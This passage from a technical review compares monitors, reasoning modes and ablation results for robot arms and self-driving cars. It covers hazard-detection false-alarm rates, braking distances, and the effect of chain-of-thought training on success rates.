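The researchers tested the language model's judgement separately, on written descriptions of odd situations facing an air taxi. GPT-4 called for a fallback in 65% of the dangerous cases when it answered at once and in 89% when it reasoned in writing first. Reasoning first also raised its false alarm rate on harmless oddities from 6% to 10%. When the researchers timed GPT-4 for the drone, its written reasoning took 19 seconds on average. They flew the drone with GPT-3.5, which took about three seconds.

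### How often the alarms are right

Sinha and colleagues also tested the alarm in CARLA, a driving simulator, using scenes based on real failures of self-driving software. In one scene a truck carried traffic lights as cargo, and in another a stop sign appeared on a billboard. The best version of the alarm caught 95% of the odd scenes and flagged 5% of the ordinary ones, while two older statistical methods caught only 40% of the odd ones.

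The simulator gave that version perfect object labels, which no real car would have. The researchers used these labels partly because their object detector sometimes described ordinary stop signs as images of stop signs.

Another version compared images directly instead of using labels. It used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It detected 86% of the odd scenes with 5% false alarms, but its record of normal driving included the routes on which the odd objects later appeared. When the researchers removed those routes from the record, false alarms rose to 57% because the alarm was reacting to unfamiliar streets. A car that used it would switch to slower thinking in new neighbourhoods, where the ordinary rules of driving still work.

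Some newer monitors keep no record and instead ask a VLM whether the scene looks abnormal. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) got a one-word answer in about half a second from a 7-billion-parameter model on a powerful desktop graphics card. On practice clips for the hazard perception part of the British driving test, the model caught 77% of the hazards but also flagged 47% of the normal clips.

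Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare hazards. A compressed version of the model caught only 11% of the hazards, but its overall accuracy was higher, at 69% compared with 60%, because most of the clips were normal and it labelled nearly all clips normal.

Some unusual scenes call for normal driving. For example, a car should drive past a stop sign on a billboard without braking. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a VLM that watches the first part of a clip, predicts what the driver ought to do, and then compares this with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% when the same VLM watched the whole clip and gave its verdict in one step.

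In a variant where annotators chose the moment of decision, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things. It caught only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose lying across the road, though these failures are usually more dangerous. The median delay in this variant was 47 seconds, so the monitor could review recordings but not warn a moving car.

| Monitor | Test material | Caught | False alarms |
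|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, perfect object labels | Simulated streets | 95% | 5% |
| Sinha and colleagues, images, familiar routes | Simulated streets | 86% | 5% |
| Sinha and colleagues, images, unfamiliar routes | Simulated streets | 99% | 57% |
| Runwal and colleagues | Hazard perception clips | 77% | 47% |
| Adejumo and colleagues, wrong actions | Generated clips | 77% | 12% |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods against each other, but the table does show how much the false-alarm rate depends on what the monitor observes.

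Robot arms can fail without anything looking unusual. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a policy may commit confidently to the wrong plan, so it proposes giving a VLM the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asking whether the robot is making progress. Even with this information, a slow robot can be hard to distinguish from a stuck one. This kind of monitor also detects a failure only once it is under way, which is acceptable when an arm is putting a spoon in the wrong drawer but much less so when a car is on the road.

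### One alert in 106

An alarm with a good detection rate can still be wrong nearly every time it goes off, because truly unusual scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is unusual, and a monitor detects 95% of unusual scenes and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unusual ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alerts that are right is

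95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 1/106.

At the 5% false-alarm rate in the best simulator result, about 1 alert in 527 would be right. At the rates on the hazard perception clips, about 1 in 6,000 would be right. A monitor that detects 95% of unusual scenes could flag only about 1 ordinary scene in 10,500 if half its alerts were to be right. None of the tests above comes close to that rate.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the car responds to them. If the monitor checks once a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. A car that pulled over each time would be useless, but one that only consulted a language model in the background might be barely affected.

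The second stage of AESOP can reduce these false alarms. If the language model rejects 90% of the false alarms and confirms 89% of the true ones, as GPT-4 did on the air-taxi descriptions, about 85 true alerts and 1,000 false ones remain. Roughly 1 alert in 13 would then be correct, but the robot would miss 15 of the 100 unusual scenes instead of 5.

Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several alerts in a row. This would filter out momentary errors, but not those caused by a misleading billboard, which persist from one frame to the next. Waiting for more alerts also delays the response. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a safety system for self-driving cars and tests it in simulation, describes a case where a rival monitor could slow the car only after three consecutive warnings. The warning didn't last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

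### What two seconds of thought cost

At 13 m/s, or about 47 km/h, a car covers 26 metres during two seconds of thought. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another

13² / (2 × 6) ≈ 14 metres,

for a total of 40. At 5 m/s, the thinking costs 10 metres and the braking about 2. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed while thinking distance grows only in proportion to it, so slowing down early helps with both but helps the braking more.

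A large model is likely to take longer than two seconds. *AutoAgent0* reports median delays of 4.4 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 4.7 seconds for Claude Opus 5 on saved driving scenes. At 13 m/s, the car would travel about 60 metres before the model answered. Smaller specialised models can be much faster, and NVIDIA reports a delay of about a tenth of a second for an Alpamayo model.

A car could also brake first and run the slower reasoning afterwards. From 13 m/s it would stop in a little over two seconds and 14 metres, plus any distance it covered before the alarm triggered the brakes. But every false alarm would then cause a hard stop, and judging by the previous calculation, there would probably be a great many of them.

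A robot can also do its slow thinking before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that queries its slow models during normal operation. A VLM marks places where a drone could land in an emergency. A language model lists about ten general kinds of danger, such as high temperatures or being near people, and FORTRESS stores an embedding of each.

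When an alarm goes off, the drone compares its surroundings with the stored dangers and plans a path to one of the stored landing places. On a real drone, each comparison took about a hundredth of a second and planning took 1.3 seconds. The model queries FORTRESS made beforehand took 4 to 16 seconds each.

The researchers also tried the danger check on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, where it is safe to be near a person or a ladder but not a person on a ladder. With the best of the embedding models, the check caught 82% of the unsafe descriptions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. Two other embedding models, which had done better on invented scenes for a self-driving boat, caught only 51% and 59%. Someone has to pick the embedding model before the robot meets the danger, so the best result in each setting probably overstates what a new robot would achieve.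 FORTRESS also depends on a separate alarm to trigger it, and on the danger resembling something on its list.

### Running both speeds at once

Companies that build driverless vehicles describe designs in which the slow model runs alongside the fast one all the time. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes one such design. A fast network combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to track the objects around the car. The slow model is a VLM that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. Both feed a third network, which predicts how other road users will move and generates a path for the car. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

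Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, with enough clear road to get past. The fast network may detect no obstacle in the car's path, but the vision-language model (VLM) can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the fast network is needed because "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. The article adds that a model that writes its answer piece by piece can take a long and unpredictable time, and may misjudge where things are or miss them.

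In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the same two problems, stating that VLMs respond too slowly to control a car from moment to moment and can't locate things accurately enough without help. Faster chips could fix the delay, but they would not help a model that recognises a fire hose but misjudges which lane the hose is in.

Waymo's arrangement doesn't need an alarm to call on the VLM, so it avoids the simplest form of the base-rate problem. But the problem may reappear in the third network, which has to use training data in which burning vehicles are rare to learn how much weight to give the VLM's signal. Waymo's posts describe the design but don't compare the car's driving with and without the VLM, so they don't show how much the slow thinking contributes.

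PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, describes a similar division of labour. Ganguli, the company's vice president of research and development, writes in *How SuperDrive's Vision-Language Model Tackles the Unexpected* that its VLM examines one or two frames a second and suggests actions such as slowing down or changing lanes, but has no access to the controls. Ganguli also writes that the trucks can see up to a kilometre ahead. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), that range gives the VLM up to 40 seconds to interpret an odd pattern of cones, but no extra time when someone steps out from behind a parked van.

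### When stopping is the wrong answer

A robot can use a fallback manoeuvre to gain time only if the manoeuvre is itself safe. A sudden stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, and stopping on a railway crossing puts a car in much greater danger. AESOP relies on engineers to supply safe fallbacks in advance, while FORTRESS searches for them during operation. Its VLM sometimes suggests landing places next to people or cars, which a later safety check has to reject.

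A robot can also fail by stopping too often. *AutoAgent0* compares several monitors on Fail2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA that pairs familiar routes with versions containing something unfamiliar. Without a monitor, the driving policy SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 63.8% of 160 routes. An adapted version of AESOP reduced this to 48.8%. A monitor that slowed the car whenever the policy's own scores suggested uncertainty reduced it to 46.3%. Most of that drop came from the unfamiliar routes, where success fell from 52.5% to 32.5%.

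This test is not quite fair to AESOP, because the developers of a competing system adapted it and ran each route only once. They suggest that AESOP intervened so often that the car couldn't make progress. Giving AESOP a wider choice of manoeuvres raised its success rate to 61.3%, still slightly lower than with no monitor.

The AutoAgent0 system itself reached 83.8%. It switches to slower thinking when the driving policy's plans are bad, so an unusual scene that the policy can handle doesn't trigger the switch. Fixed rules check each path the policy proposes for problems such as a likely collision or a failure to make progress. Only if every path fails does a VLM choose another manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, reversing or steering round an obstacle. The rules check this choice too, and if they reject it, the VLM receives the reason and tries again.

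A separate set of runs added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule checks, braking if every path fails | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better information about the scene as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Checking and braking prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate. Adding recovery manoeuvres, in which the car tries to find a way round, got many more cars to their destinations but also led to some extra collisions. Which version a researcher would prefer depends on whether they count only collisions or only successful routes.

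Reasoning accounts for only part of the gains, because the better scene information came partly from a lidar-based detector and additional trained modules that the original policy lacked. Another ablation shows the VLM's own contribution more clearly. Success was 73.0% when recovery manoeuvres were chosen at random and 77.0% when the VLM chose them. When the VLM could also adjust the details of each manoeuvre and make up to three attempts, success was 77.3% without an explanation of why the last attempt had failed and 83.4% with one.

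These routes are simulated. On a real street, a VLM that takes more than four seconds to answer would be practical only if the car could safely wait, which may be realistic behind a stationary lorry but is less so if the car is already drifting towards one.

### Learning when to think

A policy can also learn when to reason. In *OneTwoVLA*, Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025) trained a robot-arm model that begins each step by outputting a marker for either reasoning or action. After a reasoning marker, it writes a description of the scene, a plan, a summary of progress and the next step, then acts on that text until it outputs the reasoning marker again. The robot pauses for two or three seconds each time it reasons, which is usually harmless in cooking tasks.

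The model recovered from 8 of the 10 errors it made in two cooking tasks. A similar model without written reasoning recovered from 8 of 14, and a two-speed design that consulted a separate model at fixed intervals recovered from 7 of 12. These numbers are too small to show a reliable difference. In one failure, the two-speed design reported that the robot had lost its grip on an oil bottle only after the arm had moved into position to pour.

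The researchers had chosen the moments for reasoning by hand, such as the end of a subtask or the discovery of an error, and had collected hundreds of demonstrations of how to recover from the same kinds of error. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to stop and reason about familiar errors, but not that it would recognise a new kind.

Developers of driving models have used reinforcement learning to make the choice of when to reason depend less on hand-picked examples. According to *BLUE* (2026), AutoVLA learns first from examples and then from rewards to reason less in simple scenes. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) describes a model trained to answer both with and without written reasoning. The reward during training depends on which mode produces the better path, and the trained model takes 14% less time than one that always reasons. *BLUE* also describes FutureX, which chooses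 between planning immediately and running a world model first.

This kind of training teaches the policy which of its training scenes benefit from extra thought. The same network decides when to think and how to steer, so both decisions can be wrong for the same reasons. If the policy mistakes a stop sign on a billboard for an ordinary stop sign, it has no reason to think longer. Saving time on easy scenes is useful, but it doesn't show that the policy can recognise a hard scene that looks easy.

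*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) uses a separate estimate of the task's complexity to determine whether the robot acts at once, reasons first or declines to act. This decision is made outside the policy, so developers don't need to change the underlying VLA and can adjust the decision without retraining the robot. However, they again have to work out where to set the threshold.

### Asking a person

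Declining to act is more useful if someone can help. KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, has a language model propose several next steps and score each one. The robot discards the options that score below a threshold and asks for help if more than one is left. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave may find a metal bowl and a plastic one. If both options pass the threshold, it asks which bowl to use.

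KnowNo sets its threshold with conformal prediction, which uses a set of example tasks to find a threshold that keeps the correct option among the candidates in, say, 85% of them. The same rate then holds on average for new tasks from the same distribution, so the guarantee covers ordinary ambiguity but not out-of-distribution situations. A language model that assigns high confidence to a wrong option will leave the robot with only that option, and the robot won't ask for help.

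Lin and colleagues also trained their cooking robot to ask questions. When a person interrupted to request another vegetable, it asked which one. In one test it handled all 20 interruptions and requests, while the two-speed design handled 13 of 20. On kinds of interaction missing from its robot data, it succeeded 72.5% of the time after extra training on 16,000 artificial images with instructions and reasoning. It did poorly without that training, so even its ability to ask at the right time depended heavily on training beyond the robot data.

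A person choosing a vegetable can take as long as they like, but a car moving at 13 m/s travels 130 metres if it waits ten seconds for advice, so it generally has to find somewhere safe to stop before it can ask. Help can also run short when many robots need it at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

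## Experiments with written reasoning on robot arms

Slow reasoning is less dangerous for a tabletop robot arm than for a car, because the arm can usually pause safely. Ablations are also practical, because researchers can train an arm's policy with and without written reasoning and repeat each task many times.

### Writing notes before every movement

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a robot arm's policy to write notes before moving the arm. The policy restates the task, writes a plan, names the current step and describes the next movement in words. It then gives the positions of the gripper and the objects around it in the camera image, and finally outputs the movement. The method is called embodied chain of thought because the notes refer to the robot's body and surroundings as well as to the plan.

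For example, given the task of putting a carrot in a red bowl, the model generated a plan to move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl and let go. It detected that the gripper already held the carrot, so the current step was to reach the bowl. The bowl was to the robot's right, so the next movement was to the right.

The researchers generated the training notes automatically from BridgeData V2, a public collection of 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a small arm by remote control. A VLM described each scene and an object detector located the objects. Software turned the arm's recorded movement over the next four time steps into one of 729 stock phrases. Google's Gemini model then used the description and the movements to write a plan, the current step and a short explanation. Labelling more than 2.5 million moments this way took seven days. Gemini's input included the next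 movement, so its explanations are plausible reasons for what the operator did, not a record of what the operator was thinking.

The baseline was OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same demonstrations without the notes. Each model made 314 attempts on a real arm, some with the camera in its usual position and some with it in a new one. The tasks included objects missing from the robot's data, such as a screwdriver and a watermelon, and unfamiliar instructions, such as putting the edible object in the bowl. The notes raised the success rate from 44% to 66% with the usual camera position and from 30% to 64% with the new one.

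The effect varied widely between tasks. Success at putting the edible object in the bowl rose from 25% to 88% with the usual camera, but success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30%. These figures are imprecise because there were only about ten attempts at each. Still, picking out the edible object depends on knowing what things are, while putting the mushroom in the tall cup mostly requires lifting it high enough.

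A version that wrote only plans and steps, without positions or movements, succeeded 48% of the time from either camera position. From the usual camera position, that was only 4 percentage points better than a version that wrote nothing.

The notes seem to influence what the arm does. In one failure, the model labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and then reached for the hammer. The researchers also let a person interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall", and had ChatGPT rewrite the notes to match. This greatly improved the model's success rate on three hard tasks, which had been 32% without help. OpenVLA gained less from the same kind of help.

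But the experiment doesn't show that writing notes during the task caused the improvement. The notes also added information from the object detector and Gemini to the training data, and that information might have helped even if the arm had written no notes.

The notes also slow the arm down. OpenVLA produces 7 tokens for each movement, while the version with notes produces up to 350. A token is a word, part of a word or a similar unit. Even on a data-centre chip with optimised software, a policy of this kind chooses only about one action per second. A cup that slips from a gripper 80 centimetres above the floor lands in about 0.4 seconds, while the policy is still generating its notes.

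### Learning to reason without stopping to reason

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers, including Levine, then tested three explanations for why the notes help. Learning to write the notes might improve the way the network encodes a scene (its internal representation). The notes might make the link between images and movements easier to learn. Or the extra text might simply give the network more computation before it acts.

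To test the last explanation, the researchers had the network produce meaningless filler tokens in place of the notes. This lowered success by about 4 points, so the content of the notes matters. Showing the network notes in training without teaching it to write them raised success by about 3 points.

The most informative policies learned from written reasoning but didn't write any while acting. One learned to write reasoning before it learned to move. Another learned both together, but the researchers used reasoning dropout, randomly leaving the reasoning out of some training examples so that the policy could also act without it.

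| Training | Writes notes while acting | Simulated tasks | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Notes first, movements afterwards | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Both together, with reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Both together | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

The simulated tasks came from LIBERO-90, a set of 90 household tasks. Some tests changed the objects' positions and added extra objects. Each policy made 13,500 attempts. The real-arm tests again used the BridgeData setting and included unfamiliar objects and unusually high targets. The four policies made 444 real-arm attempts in total.

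In simulation, training on the notes accounted for 9.0 of the 9.2 points gained, so writing them while acting added almost nothing. On the real arm, the notes improved success by 27 points. Training on them supplied 10 to 19 of those points, depending on the method, and writing them during the task supplied the other 8 to 17. Each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 17-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but the 8-point difference could be.

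Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is so narrow that the network can memorise its notes. BridgeData contains thousands of tasks, so the network has more to work out during each one. This is plausible, although the simulated and real tests differ in other ways too. Without notes, the real arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When it reached for an unfamiliar ketchup bottle, wrench or mallet, it succeeded 67% of the time with notes but at most 22% without them. With a watermelon and a toothbrush, however, the policy that had learned the notes first did slightly better without writing any.

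*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) varies whether the written reasoning comes before or after the action, extending a finding from self-driving cars to OpenVLA on LIBERO-90. The success rate was 62.0% without reasoning, 67.1% when the model reasoned before acting and 69.2% when it chose the action first and explained it afterwards. An explanation that follows an action cannot have guided it, so the 7-point gain over the model without reasoning must come from training. But these results come from the same narrow set of tasks on which Chen and colleagues also found no benefit from writing the reasoning first.

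### Which notes help and which do damage

Researchers at Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and other institutions repeated this work on a much larger scale. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a collection of notes for 978,743 robot recordings totalling about 2,600 hours. The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one kind of note at a time and tested it on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks that includes unfamiliar objects, textures and instructions. Without notes, the model succeeded 19.0% of the time.

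| Notes in training | Change in success, in points |
|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 |
| Plan | −0.8 |
| Current step | −0.6 |
| Explanation | −1.0 |
| Boxes around objects | −1.4 |
| Next movement in words | +4.1 |
| Gripper's future path in the image | +4.8 |
| Current step, next movement and future path | +7.4 |
| All of the above and the gripper's current position | +8.2 |

Notes describing where the gripper would go next helped the network. Plans and explanations, the notes that look most like reasoning, gave slightly worse results than no notes when used alone, and helped only in combination with the more concrete notes about the gripper.

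One of the project's labels, for the task of turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, suggests why. According to the explanation, the arm needs to move down towards the knob, but the note for the next movement is to go 4 centimetres left with the gripper open. Both may be right, because the explanation covers the whole step and the note covers only the next moment. But a network that has to choose the next movement learns little from the explanation.

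Incorrect notes did more harm. When the researchers first trained the model on automatically labelled notes from BridgeData, boxes around objects lowered its success by 6.1 points and gripper positions by 5.6. The labelling software often put the same object in slightly different places in nearly identical images, so the network received conflicting labels. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* calls this contamination. Reasoning dropout, which left the notes out of half the training examples, reduced these drops to about 1 point. The researchers also improved the labels by calculating the gripper's position from the robot's own records and omitting boxes that the software was unsure about.

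The notes did not help every model. After training with notes, PaliGemma-2, one of the weaker VLMs in the comparison, fell from 26.8% to 15.4% on familiar VLABench tasks, while the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 24.8% to 40.8%. Notes may only be useful to a network that already understands the scene fairly well.

Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, let the model select its own notes. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, begins with notes that contain random combinations of plans, objects, movements and so on. The model learns to write notes and an action from the scene alone, and also to write notes after it has been shown the correct action. The method then gives each candidate set of notes a weight:

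P(notes and correct action, given the scene) / P(notes, given the scene and the correct action).

Notes that make the correct action easier to predict tend to get higher weights. The division keeps the method from favouring notes just because they are easy to write. The researchers choose notes at random in proportion to these weights and train a new policy on them. They report a 28% gain in manipulation success over a policy that writes every kind of note. The method tends to drop details such as boxes around objects unrelated to the task.

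This selection could be a problem for unusual events. If no pan smokes in the demonstrations, a note about whether a pan is smoking will not help to predict any action, so the method has no basis for keeping it. A robot in a real kitchen could still need that note. This applies Nayebi's point about untested distinctions to the choice of notes.

### Too much text before each action

More reasoning data also made one kind of policy worse. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* tested a model that generates its reasoning notes and then its movements as one sequence of tokens. Preliminary training on BridgeData raised its success on familiar VLABench tasks by 1.0 point. When the researchers added notes from three more robot datasets, success fell to 3.6 points below that of a model with no preliminary training. Success also fell on every other test they ran.

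The researchers attribute this to compounding errors, since a wrong box or a confused plan anywhere in the notes can spoil the movement that follows. But the new collections also included different robots and cameras, which could account for part of the decline, and the test didn't include the same data without notes.

The team's own policy, ERVLA, avoids the long string. Its VLM learns to write the notes, but a separate network generates the movements from the VLM's internal activity. Reasoning dropout lets ERVLA act without writing anything, and the researchers ran their main tests this way. ERVLA's success improved steadily as they added more of the same data.

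The table compares ERVLA with a version trained without any reasoning notes and with π0.5, an earlier policy from Physical Intelligence. LIBERO-Plus tests policies trained on ordinary LIBERO tasks in changed scenes, without further training.

| Test | ERVLA without notes in training | ERVLA with notes in training | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, overall | 70.8% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| Changed starting position of the robot | 43.2% | 75.3% | 75.5% |
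| Changed background | 72.6% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Changed wording | 72.6% | 87.1% | 85.9% |
| Changed camera position | 68.6% | 77.2% | 71.7% |
| VLABench, overall | 40.9% | 53.2% | 48.1% |
| Familiar tasks | 52.6% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
| Unfamiliar instructions | 44.2% | 58.0% | 48.2% |
| Common sense | 38.8% | 44.0% | 43.9% |

This is the best evidence so far that learning to reason can improve a policy that doesn't reason in words while it acts. The gains also suggest that learning to reason mostly improves how the network represents scenes and movements. The largest gain on LIBERO-Plus, 32 points, came when the robot started from a different position, a change that takes little deliberation to handle. On VLABench, the notes helped most on familiar tasks and least on the tasks meant to require common sense, where reasoning should matter most.

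Removing the notes lowered ERVLA's score on LIBERO-Plus by 16 points, but removing a component that proposes and scores several candidate movements lowered it by 25. Both versions of ERVLA in the table act without writing, so comparing them doesn't measure whether writing would have helped further.

The team then gave ERVLA, π0.5 and three other policies 100 attempts each on a real robot, after training all of them on the same ten hours of demonstrations. ERVLA succeeded 55% of the time and π0.5 53%. The largest difference was on indirect instructions, such as putting away the object that is not a fruit, where ERVLA succeeded 42% of the time and π0.5 31%, a difference of about three attempts out of 25. The original embodied chain-of-thought method succeeded 24% of the time overall, but it differs from ERVLA in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of writing while acting.

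### New objects and indirect instructions

Some instructions are hard because the robot has to work out what they refer to. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, describes a two-armed robot running a model called Lumo-1. When told to put the high-calorie, caffeinated drink behind a yellow notebook, the model is meant to infer that the drink is the regular cola, not the diet one.

Astribot tested Lumo-1 on 105 objects that were missing from its robot data, each in two layouts. It also tried 26 unfamiliar instructions twice each, and familiar objects in three new rooms. The baselines were earlier versions of Lumo-1 that produced only actions, and π0, an older Physical Intelligence policy fine-tuned on Astribot's pick-and-place data. The full model did best in every category, and π0 did particularly badly with new instructions and objects. But the full model had also received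 a lot of additional training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The complete Lumo-1 model can run in two reasoning modes. In full mode, it interprets the instruction, describes the objects, and marks positions and a path before it moves. In partial mode, it writes only the next step. Partial reasoning performed nearly as well and was much faster, so Astribot recommends it for ordinary use. Full reasoning helped with complicated instructions, where partial reasoning sometimes picked up on the objects named but missed what the instruction meant. Extra reasoning at run time therefore seems useful mainly when the instruction is hard to interpret. Since even partial mode writes something, this comparison doesn't show how well the model would do without any written reasoning.

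*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) proposes rewarding a policy when its movements match its written reasoning, because ordinary training does not explicitly link the two. Astribot used a similar reward. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds that reasoning can improve performance without reflecting how the policy makes its decisions.

Another approach is to have a separate model do the reasoning. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) observe that a VLM's reasoning helps only if the arm can carry out the resulting commands. An ordinary VLA may follow "put the carrot in the pot" but not a request to grasp something at a particular point in the image. They therefore used software to expand 38,000 task labels from BridgeData into nearly 2 million commands, ranging from whole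 tasks to movements such as "move left" and exact positions in the image.

This helps with unfamiliar objects. If the arm can't recognise a tool by name, a VLM can find the tool in the picture and direct the arm to grasp at that point. The arm may well manage this because it has handled things of a similar shape. The researchers tried both a specially trained VLM and an off-the-shelf one that could review its earlier commands and switch to another type if one wasn't working. In tests on a real arm, both did better than earlier reasoning policies and systems in which a VLM gives only one type of command.

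In this design, the VLM has to reason while the robot works, because the arm's policy receives the VLM's commands and not the original task. The improvement over other two-part systems therefore shows the value of a better way to turn reasoning into movement. Measuring how much the reasoning itself contributes would require giving the same arm fixed or random commands.

### How unusual the test cases were

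The held-out cases in these experiments are mostly new objects, new wording, new rooms, and changes in lighting, camera angle or starting position. These cases do test generalisation, but they are much less unusual than a fire truck across the road or a drawer that won't open. The wrench, for example, is new to the arm's data, but it stays where it is and behaves like any other object of its size. None of the tests is designed around a change in physics, such as a bottle much heavier than it looks.

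The arm also doesn't have to detect that anything is wrong, because an instruction such as "put away the object that is not a fruit" includes what is special about the task. In a truly unusual situation, the robot would get an ordinary instruction and have to detect that it no longer made sense.

Even ordinary clutter is still difficult for robot policies. On the real robot, ERVLA succeeded in 96% of attempts when the table was clear and 44% when there were other objects to ignore, such as toy fruit or differently coloured cars. The figures for π0.5 were almost the same, at 97% and 45%. Policies that fail this often around everyday objects are not yet a good test of how well reasoning would help a robot handle an emergency.

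Writing notes during the task may still help more in stranger situations than it does in these tests. Training can build in reasoning only about the kinds of scene that the training notes describe. In a scene unlike anything in the robot's data, the policy would have to draw on its VLM's general knowledge. The results on the real arm are consistent with writing helping more when tasks are more varied.

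However, training on robot data can erode that knowledge. Lumo-1 got worse at following unfamiliar instructions after a long stage of training on robot movements, and recovered only when Astribot added reasoning. Zawalski and colleagues found that their model lost its ability to answer ordinary questions. They preserved this ability by mixing general images and text into the training. The new model followed the instruction "bring coke can to Taylor Swift" in all four attempts, while the original failed every time. The new model did no better than the original in 106 attempts at their standard tasks, so those tests would not have shown that it had kept this knowledge.

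## Experiments with written reasoning in self-driving cars

A moving car can't pause to write out its reasoning as a tabletop robot arm can, so a driving model has to keep its reasoning short and turn it into a path within a fraction of a second. NVIDIA built a model that does this and compared it with versions trained on the same clips without reasoning.

### How Alpamayo-R1 gets from reasons to a path

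NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA that takes in video from two forward-facing cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. The model writes a sentence or two about what the car should do and why, then generates a path for about the next six seconds.

Many driving datasets already included written explanations, but NVIDIA found three common faults in them. Some explanations were too vague to correspond to any action, such as advice to be cautious. Some gave reasons that had little to do with the driver's decision, such as sunny weather. Others referred to events later in the clip, because the labeller had watched all of it. A model trained on this last kind learns to justify its actions with events that haven't happened yet.

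NVIDIA's own labels, called Chain of Causation, tie each decision to causes that were visible beforehand. The labeller first watches only the two seconds before a key moment, which is usually half a second before the driver brakes or steers, and lists anything that might influence the driver, such as a stopped car or a pedestrian near a crossing. The labeller then watches the next six seconds and selects the driver's decision from a fixed list, with at most one entry for speed and one for steering. The finished label links the decision to its causes in plain language. AI models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the 700,000 clips by a similar procedure.

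A VLM called Cosmos-Reason writes the reasoning, and a separate network generates the path. This network starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. A formula then converts these into positions on the road. The network can use the VLM's internal record of the video, the car's motion and the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore influence the path, but the network could also generate the path from the video alone.

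NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to discourage this. A large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 against the label. A set of rules checks whether the text and the path agree on both speed and steering, and gives a reward of 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A third reward favours smooth paths that avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's. NVIDIA added the rewards one at a time:

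| Training | Grade for reasoning | Text and path agree | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reward for agreement as well | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With reward for safety as well | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the explanations but made the car's path less likely to match them. The reward for agreement between the explanation and the path fixed this and also brought the path closer to the human driver's. However, the safety reward, which doesn't depend on the written reasoning, produced the largest fall in close encounters with other road users.

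### The same model with and without reasoning

For the main ablation, NVIDIA fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on the same clips in three ways. One version learned only to output paths, another to name the manoeuvre first, and the third to write the full reasoning.

In the open-loop test, each version proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. With the route provided, the error was 0.834 metres for paths alone, 0.821 with named manoeuvres and 0.794 with reasoning, a reduction of 4.8% from paths alone. On a set of hard scenes, the three errors were 0.994, 0.928 and 0.868 metres, so reasoning reduced the error by 12.7%. About half of that reduction came from naming the manoeuvre, and the rest came from stating the causes.

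Reasoning helped more on the hard scenes, which is encouraging because the proposal implies that it should. But scoring the best of six paths is generous, because a car can drive only one. The test also gives higher scores to paths that resemble one person's driving, even though an unusual scene may have several sensible responses.

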